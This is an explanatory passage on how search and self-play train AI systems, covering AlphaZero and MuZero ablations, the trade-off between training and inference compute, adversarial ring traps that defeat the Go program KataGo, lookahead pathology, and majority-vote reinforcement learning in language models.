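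### Chess, shogi and perfect play

AlphaZero showed that the method was not specific to Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go with almost the same settings. They dropped the requirement that a new network win 55% of its games against the current best before replacing it, and always used the latest network to generate the labels.

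In chess, AlphaZero overtook the 2016 version of Stockfish after four hours of training on about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. It then played three matches of 100 games, with one minute per move:

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero's advantage came from choosing which positions to examine, a skill it had learned from its own earlier searches.

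Better networks continue to produce better searches. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Leela, with a new network design, outperformed Stockfish and other programs in several elite computer tournaments. However, Stockfish was rated higher than Leela, at 3,652 to 3,444, in an April 2026 rating list cited in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

Ratings only compare players with each other, but in small games researchers can also measure how close a program comes to perfect play. Jones did this on Hex boards up to 9×9, where the program MoHex can play perfectly. His best programs matched MoHex in 128-game tests, and training one to that level on the 9×9 board took just under three hours on one graphics processor. The compute required for perfect play grew about sevenfold each time the board became one cell wider. If that trend continued, a 13×13 board would need about 2,400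 times as much compute as a 9×9 board.

A strong player can match a perfect opponent without knowing the best move in every position, because it can avoid the positions it plays badly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) used a more demanding test in Connect Four and Chomp, a game in which players take turns removing squares from a rectangle. An exact solver checked the program's moves in full games and in randomly chosen positions. AlphaZero-style training produced strong players, but they did not consistently make perfect moves.

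### What the game supplied

None of these programs needed human games to learn from, but the game itself supplied a lot of information, including exact rules. A search could therefore be wrong about how good a future position was, but not about whether a sequence of moves led to it.

The rules had to be ones that a program could apply without human judgment. The usual ways of scoring Go do not give a clear result if the players stop before settling the boundaries of their territory, so Silver and colleagues trained with a formal scoring system that gives every final position a result. They also ended any game that reached 722 moves. They used the symmetry of the Go board to turn each training position into eight. AlphaZero did not do this, because chess and shogi lack the same symmetry.

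The second part was the result of each finished game, which is known with certainty. Over many games, these results measure how often players of the current strength win from a given kind of position. A single result does not show whether a position was winning with best play, because a player who is ahead can still make a mistake. As the players make fewer mistakes, the results become a better guide to the position's true value.

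To save time, AlphaGo Zero resigned games when its own estimates indicated that it was clearly losing, so the results of these games depended partly on the estimates. As a check, it played 10% of games to the end regardless and used their exact results to set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would be in games it could have won.

The third part was an opponent of the right strength. If a beginner played only against a champion, it would lose every game and learn little from the results about which of its moves were better. In self-play, both sides start out equally weak, so each wins some games, and the opponent becomes stronger as the network improves. But both sides also share the same blind spots and may never play the moves that would expose them. People have since beaten KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human player, by exploiting a mistake that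 its self-play training had not corrected.

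## How much search is needed, and what do the labels contribute?

A program like AlphaGo Zero uses search to produce training labels, to choose moves in the training games, and to choose moves when the finished program plays. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much each use matters by switching the three off separately in MuZero, which learns its own model of the game.

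### Better labels and better situations

They used eight tasks. Two were 9×9 Go and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Three were video games: Ms. Pacman, Hero and a simplified game called Minipacman. In the other three, the program controlled a simulated body and had to swing a double pendulum upright (Acrobot), run (Cheetah) or stand up (Humanoid). The full program ran between 10 and 150 simulations per move, depending on the task. They scored each version on a scale where 0 is the performance of an untrained network and 100 is that of the full program.

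The most basic version looked only one step ahead to make its labels and chose all its moves without search. Its median score was 46.7. Using full search only for the labels raised the score to 68.5, and using it only to choose moves during training raised it to 66.7. Doing both raised it to 90.3. Search at test time accounted for the rest of the improvement.

The two gains, of 21.8 and 20.0 points, almost add up to the gain from using both. However, the basic version's model also learned to predict only one step ahead, while the others learned to predict five, so some of their improvement over the basic version may have come from learning to predict further ahead.

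| Task | Search for labels only | Search for training moves only | Both, without search at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |

Choosing better moves during training helps about as much as making better labels, because the network learns only from the situations it reaches. If it plays without search, most of its training data comes from weak play, and even excellent labels for that data teach it little about what to do in the situations that good play would reach. When search chooses the moves, the program reaches more of the situations that arise in good play and records the real rewards that follow.

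Acrobot is the clearest case. The program earns a reward only when the pendulum is close to upright. With search labels alone it earned none, presumably because the network hardly ever got the pendulum there. The learned model was part of the problem too, since the same setup earned some reward when Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to predict what the program would observe.

The opposite was true in Sokoban, where good training moves did not help when the labels were one-step, perhaps because a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable long before the failure is visible.

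The last column compares the network's quick competence with the full program's. On six of the eight tasks, the network without search kept at least 87% of the full program's score. In Sokoban, it solved 85% of the puzzles without search and 97% with it. The large gap between AlphaGo Zero's network and its search is therefore not typical of all tasks. In 9×9 Go, the network won 40% of its games against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, and the full program won 72%, a difference of about 235 Elo points.

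These results could mean that the student had absorbed nearly everything its labeller could do, or that most of the tasks did not require much lookahead. Hamrick and colleagues take the second possibility seriously and suggest that many popular test environments, perhaps even Sokoban, do not fully test a program's ability to reason.

### Deeper and larger searches

They also limited the search depth while keeping the number of simulations the same. A limit of two steps made little difference on most tasks, and the resulting networks were reasonably strong even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper search still helped in Sokoban, Go, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, but it made performance worse in Minipacman.

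Simplifying the search had even less effect. In one version, the program used the selection rule only for the first move of each simulation and then sampled moves from the network's policy. This made no detectable difference except in Go. This version needs no tree, so it is much easier to run in parallel.

The number of simulations during training mattered more. Increasing it from a low level improved the network on every task, but increasing it too far made the results worse on many of them. The network learned Ms. Pacman well with two simulations per move. It did not learn Go at all with very small searches, although Gumbel AlphaZero later did so by choosing more carefully which moves to try.

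Extra search was also of limited use after training. On the seven tasks other than Go, the full program scored 7.4 percentage points higher than the network without search. But raising the number of simulations from the usual level to 625 lowered the median score by 4.7 points.

The worst failure came from breadth-first search, which tries every move at one depth before going deeper and ignores the network's policy. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each once and choose the one with the highest estimated value. This did much worse than following the policy without search. It failed even when the program used the real game to work out what each action would do, so the fault had to be in the value estimates.

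Hamrick and colleagues attribute this to unreliable values for moves the policy rarely makes, since those moves lead to situations that seldom appear in the training data. Breadth-first search explores these moves as much as any others, and choosing the move with the highest value favours overestimates. If five moves are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate will be too high by 1.16 standard deviations on average. Ordinary tree search avoids much of this problem by following the policy to positions that are common in the training data.

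### Searching with a learned model

MuZero searches using a neural network that predicts the consequences of each move, rather than the true rules that AlphaZero uses. This adds a second source of error. The network learns to predict only rewards, values and the policy, and is not trained to reproduce the board or the screen.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the total reward that MuZero's learned models predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward that the sequence actually earned. The tests used Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. The predictions were almost exact for short sequences, but less accurate for longer ones and for those that MuZero was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training gave very inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that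 MuZero learned later.

This limits what a search can discover, because if the model wrongly predicts a low reward for a better way of playing, the search will avoid it. He and colleagues tested this by giving every action the same prior and replacing the value network with random play. This search worked with the true rules, but with the learned model it had only some success in Cart Pole and failed completely in the other two.

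With the policy prior restored, search with the learned model improved on the policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than search with the true rules. In Breakout, it never did better than the policy. The prior helped partly by keeping the search close to what the program usually did, where the model was most accurate. The complete MuZero, which also uses its value network, played substantially better with search than without it in all three environments.

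A learned model can therefore help improve a policy, but mostly in small steps. After each step, the program has to act in the real environment again so the model can learn about the situations the improved policy reaches.

Some of the model's errors cancel out. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on five games, along with a decoder that turned its internal predictions back into boards and screens. In Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, some search trees included moves onto occupied points or continued after one player had won. The value estimates still stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

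In Go, individual value predictions became less accurate further into the future, but their average was much more accurate because some were too high and others too low. Averaging did not help in Pong, where the errors were consistently in the same direction.

The effect of more search at test time also varied by game. In Go and Gomoku, performance kept improving as Guei and colleagues added simulations. In Pong, it stayed the same because the program already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, it fell once the number of simulations reached the thousands.

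Search can add little even when it uses accurate rules. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained MuZero programs the real simulator, searches of 25 to 625 simulations raised the median score by only about 2 points. The score on Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the simulator also revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

### The exchange rate in Hex

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes search and training as two ways to get the same result. A developer can use more compute for search on every query, or use it once in training to build the result into the model's weights.

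Jones's Hex experiments measured how far extra training compute can replace search during play. The programs trained with searches of 64 positions per move, and Jones then tested them with searches of 1 to 512. Ten times as much training compute let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. This held down to a search of a single position, where the program relied on the network's immediate judgment.

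Whether it is worth training more to search less depends on how much the program will play. Suppose training takes T compute and all the search over the program's lifetime takes I. Training ten times as long changes the total from T + I to 10T + I/15, which is lower only if I is more than about 9.6 times T. Searching more therefore takes less total compute for a few tournament games, but training more may take less for a program that serves millions of users.

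Jones had expected test-time search to take much less compute than training, and was surprised by how easily one kind of compute could replace the other. Jones suggests that training takes more compute in absolute terms because it has to improve the network's output across all the positions it might meet, while a search has to find a good move in only one.

However, search can't always replace training. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman programs on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new mazes. Search with the true simulator helped, especially after training on few mazes, but the scores levelled off far below those of programs trained on the new type of maze.

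### When the student is too small

The exchange also requires a network large enough to learn from the labels. Jones trained networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024. Each one started at the level of random play and improved until it reached a plateau, after which further improvement required a larger network. While performance was still improving, the best programs gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, so a program with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of the games.

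A larger network does not always play better. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) compared AlphaZero networks of different sizes, each using 300 search steps per move. Playing strength rose steadily with size in Connect Four and Pentago, but in Oware and Checkers it rose and then fell. The largest Oware networks still had room to improve, since programs with different training settings reached higher ratings.

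The likely cause is how often the same late positions appear in the training data. In most games, the number of possible positions grows so quickly that any particular late position is rare. But Oware and Checkers games tend to converge on a small set of endings, so the same late positions appear often. The larger networks became better at judging these positions and worse at judging the early ones that matter more for winning.

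In Connect Four, too, Neumann and Gros found that the networks judged common positions more accurately than rare ones, even though a conventional solver took much longer to solve the common ones. Accuracy can therefore depend more on how often a position is labelled than on how difficult it is.

### The exchange rate in language models

Reinforcement learning for language models has similar plateaus. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to study how the share of mathematics problems a model solves grows with the compute C spent on this training. They fitted the formula

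R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where R₀ is the starting level, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of compute that gives half of the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. With B at 2, about the value they found for their final method, three times C_mid gives 90% of the possible gain and ten times gives 99%.

The ceiling depended on the student. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the final performance of an 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 14,000 slowed its progress at first but raised the ceiling. Some apparent ceilings came from technical details. For example, calculating the model's final outputs with greater numerical precision raised one ceiling from 52% to 61%.

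*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that the curve usually plateaus only at a late stage that most compute budgets do not reach. Until then, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points.

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), used OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models to estimate how much inference compute extra reinforcement learning can replace. For o1, a hundred times more inference compute raised the score on AIME problems from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, ten times more reinforcement learning can replace about three times more inference compute, far less than the factor of fifteen in Hex. Later charts fitted this pattern, with o3 matching o1's score using about a third as many tokens after about ten times as much reinforcement learning.

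The comparison with Hex is loose because Jones counted all the compute used to train a network from scratch, whereas Ord counted only the reinforcement learning, which came after training on text that used much more compute. When the original reinforcement learning used little compute, increasing it tenfold adds little. By the same calculation as before, the increase saves compute overall if lifetime inference would otherwise use more than 13.5 times as much compute as the original reinforcement learning. That threshold is 13.5% of the compute used for training on text if the original reinforcement learning used 1% as much, and 13.5 times that compute if the two used the same amount.

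A bigger difference is that reinforcement learning often makes language models use more inference compute, whereas training in Hex replaced search. In Ord's comparison of two Claude models, the reasoning model did slightly better than the earlier model when both used the same number of tokens. Most of its advantage came from making good use of answers about thirty times as long, so training mainly made a longer search worthwhile.

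Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that Ord's estimate rests on too little data. The original chart showed only a few points, and OpenAI had removed the compute figures from it. Better training methods can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best method improved more than twice as fast as a common older one. The article also points out that after reinforcement learning, models can do some tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference.

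Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 per year. This is partly because larger models are distilled into smaller ones. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, scoring about 27% took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million with a newer model that December. The cost fell only about threefold because the newer model's tokens were more expensive. Benchmarks may overstate the savings, since heavily distilled models seem less reliable on unfamiliar tasks.

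The best balance between training and inference also depends on whether there is a way to pick out the right answer from the samples. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculated which model a developer should train if it will answer each question many times. A sample from a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, so one sample from a 70-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 70 from a 1-billion-parameter model. When they included this compute, the best choice was a much smaller model, trained on much more text, than under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. They confirmed this by training such models, all with fewer than a billion parameters.

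But Roberts and colleagues measured performance by coverage, so a labeller gets the full benefit only if it has a perfect checker. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from a simplified mathematical model in which a scoring function chooses among the samples. In that model, extra samples are a better use of compute than extra training data when the scoring function is accurate and the task is easy enough, but their advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

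## Why does more search leave some mistakes in place?

More search usually makes a Go program stronger, but some mistakes remain even with millions of simulations per move. The clearest example is KataGo, an open-source program that learns from self-play much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

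### A weak player that beats KataGo

The opponent started with random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo, first early versions that did no search, then the strongest version with more and more search. During its own search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it needed to query the network but not to see its weights.

The first successful trick was to get KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the opponent then won under the formal scoring rules. Without search, KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 games, even though it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move. The trick stopped working with just 32 simulations per move, presumably because the end of the game was only a move or two away, so search could reach it and get the true result from the rules.

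Wang and colleagues next barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and trained a new opponent with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The opponent won 95.7% of its games against this defended version when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which they estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players. Against the undefended version, the opponent won 97% of games at the same setting, 82% when KataGo ran one million simulations per move, and 72% at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them may be chance, but the drop from 97% is too large to be chance.

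The same opponent that nearly always beats KataGo loses to amateurs. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and earned a beginner's rank. Elo ratings cannot represent this, because they predict that any player who beats KataGo that often will also beat an amateur.

The opponent wins by setting a trap. It leaves a small group of stones for KataGo to surround, and KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring, which the opponent slowly encloses from outside and captures by filling every empty point next to it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Someone who had played Go for a few months might see the danger in time.

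The ring itself seems to cause the mistake. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The change barely affected the score, the best move or which stones were safe, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

### Why the search misses the capture

In a ring position, the network's priors and value estimates both steer the search away from the danger. If the network evaluates the ring as safe, moves that protect it seem wasted, as do the opponent's moves to enclose it. The search may try some of these moves, but the network still evaluates the ring as safe in the positions that follow. A simulation has to get close to the capture before the value estimate changes.

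Longer traps are therefore much harder for search to detect. Suppose each move in the trap gets a fifth of the simulations that reach the position before it. About one simulation in 15,600 would then reach the end of a six-move trap, and about one in 391,000 would reach the end of an eight-move trap. Even when a simulation gets there, the first bad result is averaged with many good ones.

Wang and colleagues measured the length of the traps that beat KataGo by counting the moves from its last chance to save the game to the capture. The average was 6.4 moves when KataGo used a small search and lost to an early version of the opponent, and 8.4 when it used ten million simulations and lost to the final version. The opponent had probably learned to set longer traps while training against larger searches.

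More search still helps. An expert player picked ten positions, each KataGo's last chance to win a game it had lost, and Wang and colleagues gave KataGo more simulations in each:

| Simulations | Positions where KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

KataGo lost games to the early version of the opponent while using a million simulations per move. In five positions from those games, it still chose a losing move after a billion simulations.

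### Why the labels repeat the mistake

Self-play training would correct the value estimate if rings were regularly captured in the games. But rings are rare in normal play, and when one does appear, the same network is playing both sides. If the network doesn't see how to capture the ring, the ring survives, and the result seems to confirm that it was safe. The network's estimate can then be accurate for games between copies of KataGo but badly wrong for games against an opponent that can capture the ring.

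The move labels have the same problem. If the search finds no danger, it gives little probability to the move that would save the ring, and the student learns to ignore that move. Training on these labels does not remove the error, because the labels contain it. Majority voting has a similar weakness when a language model's most common answer is wrong.

This account is partly conjecture, but several results support it. Wang and colleagues suggest that KataGo misjudged the passing trick because those games were so unlike its self-play games. The opponent's network, which had trained on such games, predicted a 98.6% win rate for the opponent, which won 98.8% of the time. So a network can learn to judge these positions if its training data contains them.

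Another possible cause was the design of KataGo's network. It is a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer, David Wu, had suggested that it might have learned a local test for group safety that fails on large groups. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by training a program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. The program learned only from self-play and reached roughly the level of top professionals with 32,768 simulations per move. An opponent retrained to attack it still won 78% of games when the program used 65,536 simulations per move. Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play is a likely remaining cause.

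Self-play is probably not the whole explanation. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One was convolutional, and the other mixed convolutional and transformer layers. In games that started from ring positions, the convolutional network lost to Wang and colleagues' opponent 70% of the time, and the mixed network lost 24%. Human games may also contain few captured rings, since good players avoid losing stones this way, so a network's design seems to affect how well it handles situations it has rarely seen. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new opponent against the mixed network, and KataGo's history shows that resisting an old opponent is much easier than resisting a new one.

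### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, Wu began using hand-picked ring positions to start about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games. This gave the training loop information that self-play had not produced. Within months, the original opponent was losing almost every game. But after the opponent was trained further against the repaired program, it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations, still by capturing rings.

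Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on later versions. They also tried a more thorough repair, with nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest opponent and then trained the opponent to beat the new KataGo. This table shows how often opponents trained against each version won:

| Version of KataGo | 4,096 simulations per move | More simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repairs (2022) | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
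| After 5 months of ring positions | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| After 12 months | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| After 17 months | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |

The rows show that each repair left a weakness that an attacker could find with far less compute than KataGo's training had used. The opponent that won 56% of games against the 17-month version had used about 9% as much. The rows do not show that KataGo got worse as its training continued, because the opponents also received different amounts and kinds of training.

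Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, such as a larger ring or a different group of stones inside it. A person would defend against all of them by capturing the inner group first. KataGo seems to have learned to handle the examples and close variants without learning the general rule. One opponent found an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. That opponent beat the 12-month version in 91% of games at 512 simulations.

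In the nine-round repair, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. The repaired version was also weaker in normal games, losing 66% of the time to the 2022 version when both used 4,096 simulations.

Still, the repairs made attacks harder, and search helped more against some attacks than others. One new opponent won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. A reader's comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the research, suggests that some later attacks delay the collapse until it is too many moves away for the network to detect. More search can overcome such a delay if the trap is short enough.

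KataGo is still strong on average. In July 2026, it lost a three-game match by two games to one to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, but Shin received a two-stone handicap in each game and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. According to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), the handicap was worth 18.5 points at the start of the deciding game and gave Shin an estimated 99% chance of winning.

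A month later, the former world champion Ke Jie said people could beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program nine extra stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). This was a livestream remark, not a test of a current program, but an expert player on Wang and colleagues' team had already used the ring trap to win with the same nine-stone disadvantage.

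### When deeper search makes choices worse

KataGo lost less often when it searched more, but in some games deeper search makes a program's choices worse. This effect is called *lookahead pathology*. Beal, Nau and Pearl studied it in artificial games in the early 1980s, as Nguyen and Ramanujan recount in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022).

Looking further ahead can make a program more likely to misjudge a position. Suppose a program judges whether positions are won or lost, and each judgment has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. In the current position, it is the opponent's turn and every reply loses. Without lookahead, the program judges the position correctly 90% of the time. If it looks one move ahead and assumes the opponent will choose the best reply, it must judge every reply correctly to get the position right. The chance of this is 81% with two replies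 and 4% with 30, because each additional reply is another one the program could mistake for a good move.

This assumes that the errors are independent and just as common one move later. In real games, the errors are usually related because neighbouring positions resemble each other, and they usually become less common because a position is often easier to judge as its consequences play out. Nau and colleagues concluded in 2010 that pathology is worst when there are many possible moves, nearby positions have little in common, and the evaluation has only a few possible values. They found it in some parts of chess and some variants of the board game Kalah, but it was not widespread in real games.

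Nguyen and Ramanujan showed that MCTS can have the same problem. They built artificial games in which at least one move from a winning position preserves the win, and each of the others loses it with a probability called the *critical rate*. At a critical rate of 1, only one move preserves the win, and more search led to worse decisions in all their main experiments. At 0.9, more search made decisions worse mostly when there were many possible moves and the search explored widely. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

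Better evaluations do not always solve the problem. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that at a critical rate of 1, MCTS can get worse with more search even if it has the true value of every position it visits. This happens when its settings make it explore so widely that it spreads simulations almost evenly, somewhat like the breadth-first search that failed in Sokoban.

More search leaves some mistakes in place because MCTS averages over the positions it searches. Suppose every position has two moves, and the program must choose between a winning move and a losing one. Right after the winning move, 100% of positions are wins, compared with 0% after the losing move. One move later, the figures are 100% and 50%, then 50% and 25%, then 75% and 62.5%. The gap halves with each move. If the search looks ten moves past the first, each option contains 2,047 positions, and the winning option has only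 11 more wins than the losing one. A program that averages over this tree has to detect a difference of about half a percentage point, although it would always choose correctly if it evaluated only the two immediate positions.

Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that the critical rate was above 0.9 in roughly 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled, using deep Stockfish searches as a stand-in for the true values. But chess programs generally benefit from deeper search, so a high critical rate does not cause pathology by itself. Pathology also depends on how evenly the search explores and how closely the values of neighbouring positions are related. Nguyen and Ramanujan therefore recommend measuring how performance changes with the amount of search in each application before relying on a larger search.

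## What does a language model learn from its own majority vote?

In Go, search labels can repeat the network's mistakes, but the rules still decide who won each game. A language model that trains on its own majority vote has no such outside check, because the labels come only from its own answers. This training has still doubled or tripled some models' scores in competition mathematics, but longer training has left one model giving nearly the same answer to every question.

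### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions in a test without using the answers. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), repeats five steps:

1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response. The most common one becomes the *pseudo-label*, which training treats as if it were known to be correct.
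3. Each response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. To save compute, it uses only 32 of the 64 responses.
5. The updated model answers the next batch of questions, so the labels change as the model does.

This table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct before and after training. AMC is an easier contest than AIME, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

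| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The 7B model also improved on tests whose questions it had not trained on, so it had learned more than a list of answers. The gains were smaller on harder problems. When Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.5B model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest.

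The student also became better than its first labeller. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) quotes a MATH-500 accuracy of 66.4% for the 7B model's majority vote over 64 samples before training. After training, accuracy was 83.4% for a single attempt and 85.2% for the vote. This passes the strict test from the first section if the labeller chooses by majority vote, but it does not show that the student exceeded the starting model's coverage.

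Part of the gain probably comes from learning to finish an answer and put it in a form that a program can extract, which can add many points on problems the model can already solve. With responses limited to 3,072 tokens, the 1.5B model's average response on the easiest MATH-500 problems shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. For another base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues found that a program could extract an answer from only 67% of responses at the start of training on true answers, but from 84% by the eighth step.

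### How a wrong label can give the right reward

At first, only 37% of the 7B model's pseudo-labels on AIME 2024 were right, but 92% of the rewards matched those that true answers would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". The model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its responses because its mistakes were varied. If the leading wrong answer has 17% of the responses, the right answer 5%, and other wrong answers the remaining 78%, the method uses the wrong label but still correctly gives those 78% a reward of 0.

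This matters less than it may seem, because all the responses that earn a reward in this example are wrong. Training makes many wrong answers less likely but makes the leading one more likely. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, argue that this effect is a major reason the model converges too quickly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, and its answers came to agree with one another much faster when it was trained on its majority vote than when it was trained on the true answers. With majority-vote training, accuracy rose from 7.5% to 22.1%, then levelled off once agreement neared its maximum. A model trained on the true answers to the same 30 problems reached 62.7%, though it may have memorised some of those answers.

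Multiple-choice questions leave less room for mistakes to vary, which may be one reason why the gains on GPQA were small.

### The sharpening theorem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this training does to a single question. Each update tries to maximise the average reward minus b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old model, where b is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. The exact solution multiplies the old probability of each response by e^(reward/b) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Only responses with the majority answer earn a reward of 1, so if that answer has a share p, one full update changes the share to

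p e^(1/b) / (p e^(1/b) + 1 − p).

In other words, each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/b), whether or not the answer is right. With b = 1, the question from the first section, where a wrong answer leads by 45% to 40%, develops like this:

| Full updates | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| 1 | 69% | 23% | 8% |
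| 2 | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| 3 | 94% | 4% | 2% |

If the answer with 45% had been the right one, the same three updates would have made the model right 94% of the time.

In practice, each training step makes only part of the full update. He and colleagues proved that the majority answer's share still converges to 1 if the same answer stays in the lead and every step raises its share. The responses that lead to this answer keep their relative probabilities, so the model does not learn better ways of reaching it. The earlier paper *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proved a similar result for voting rewards.

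The penalty does not prevent this because each round measures it from the latest model. If every round measured it from the original model, the wrong answer's share would stop at 69% with b = 1. But developers often use much weaker penalties. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) sets b to 0.001, which makes e^(1/b) a number with 435 digits.

This kind of training is an example of *sharpening*, which moves probability onto answers the model already favoured. Huang, Block and colleagues proposed sharpening as a general account of self-improvement in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024). In their account, the model rates its own responses, and training then makes it likely to produce the highly rated ones at the first attempt. This saves inference compute, but the quality of the answers depends on whether the model's original preferences were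 right.

If the theorem applied exactly to every question, the student's final accuracy would equal the share of questions on which the starting model's majority vote was right. The TTRL students finished above that level, and models in longer runs finished far below it. The theorem treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same parameters to answer all of them, so training on one question changes its answers to others.

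### From early gains to collapse

Shafayat and colleagues used the same voting reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three large training sets, then tested it on other problems. With two of the sets, its peak accuracy was about the same as that of a model trained on true answers. With the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 competition problems, it improved just as fast at first. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained on true answers kept improving.

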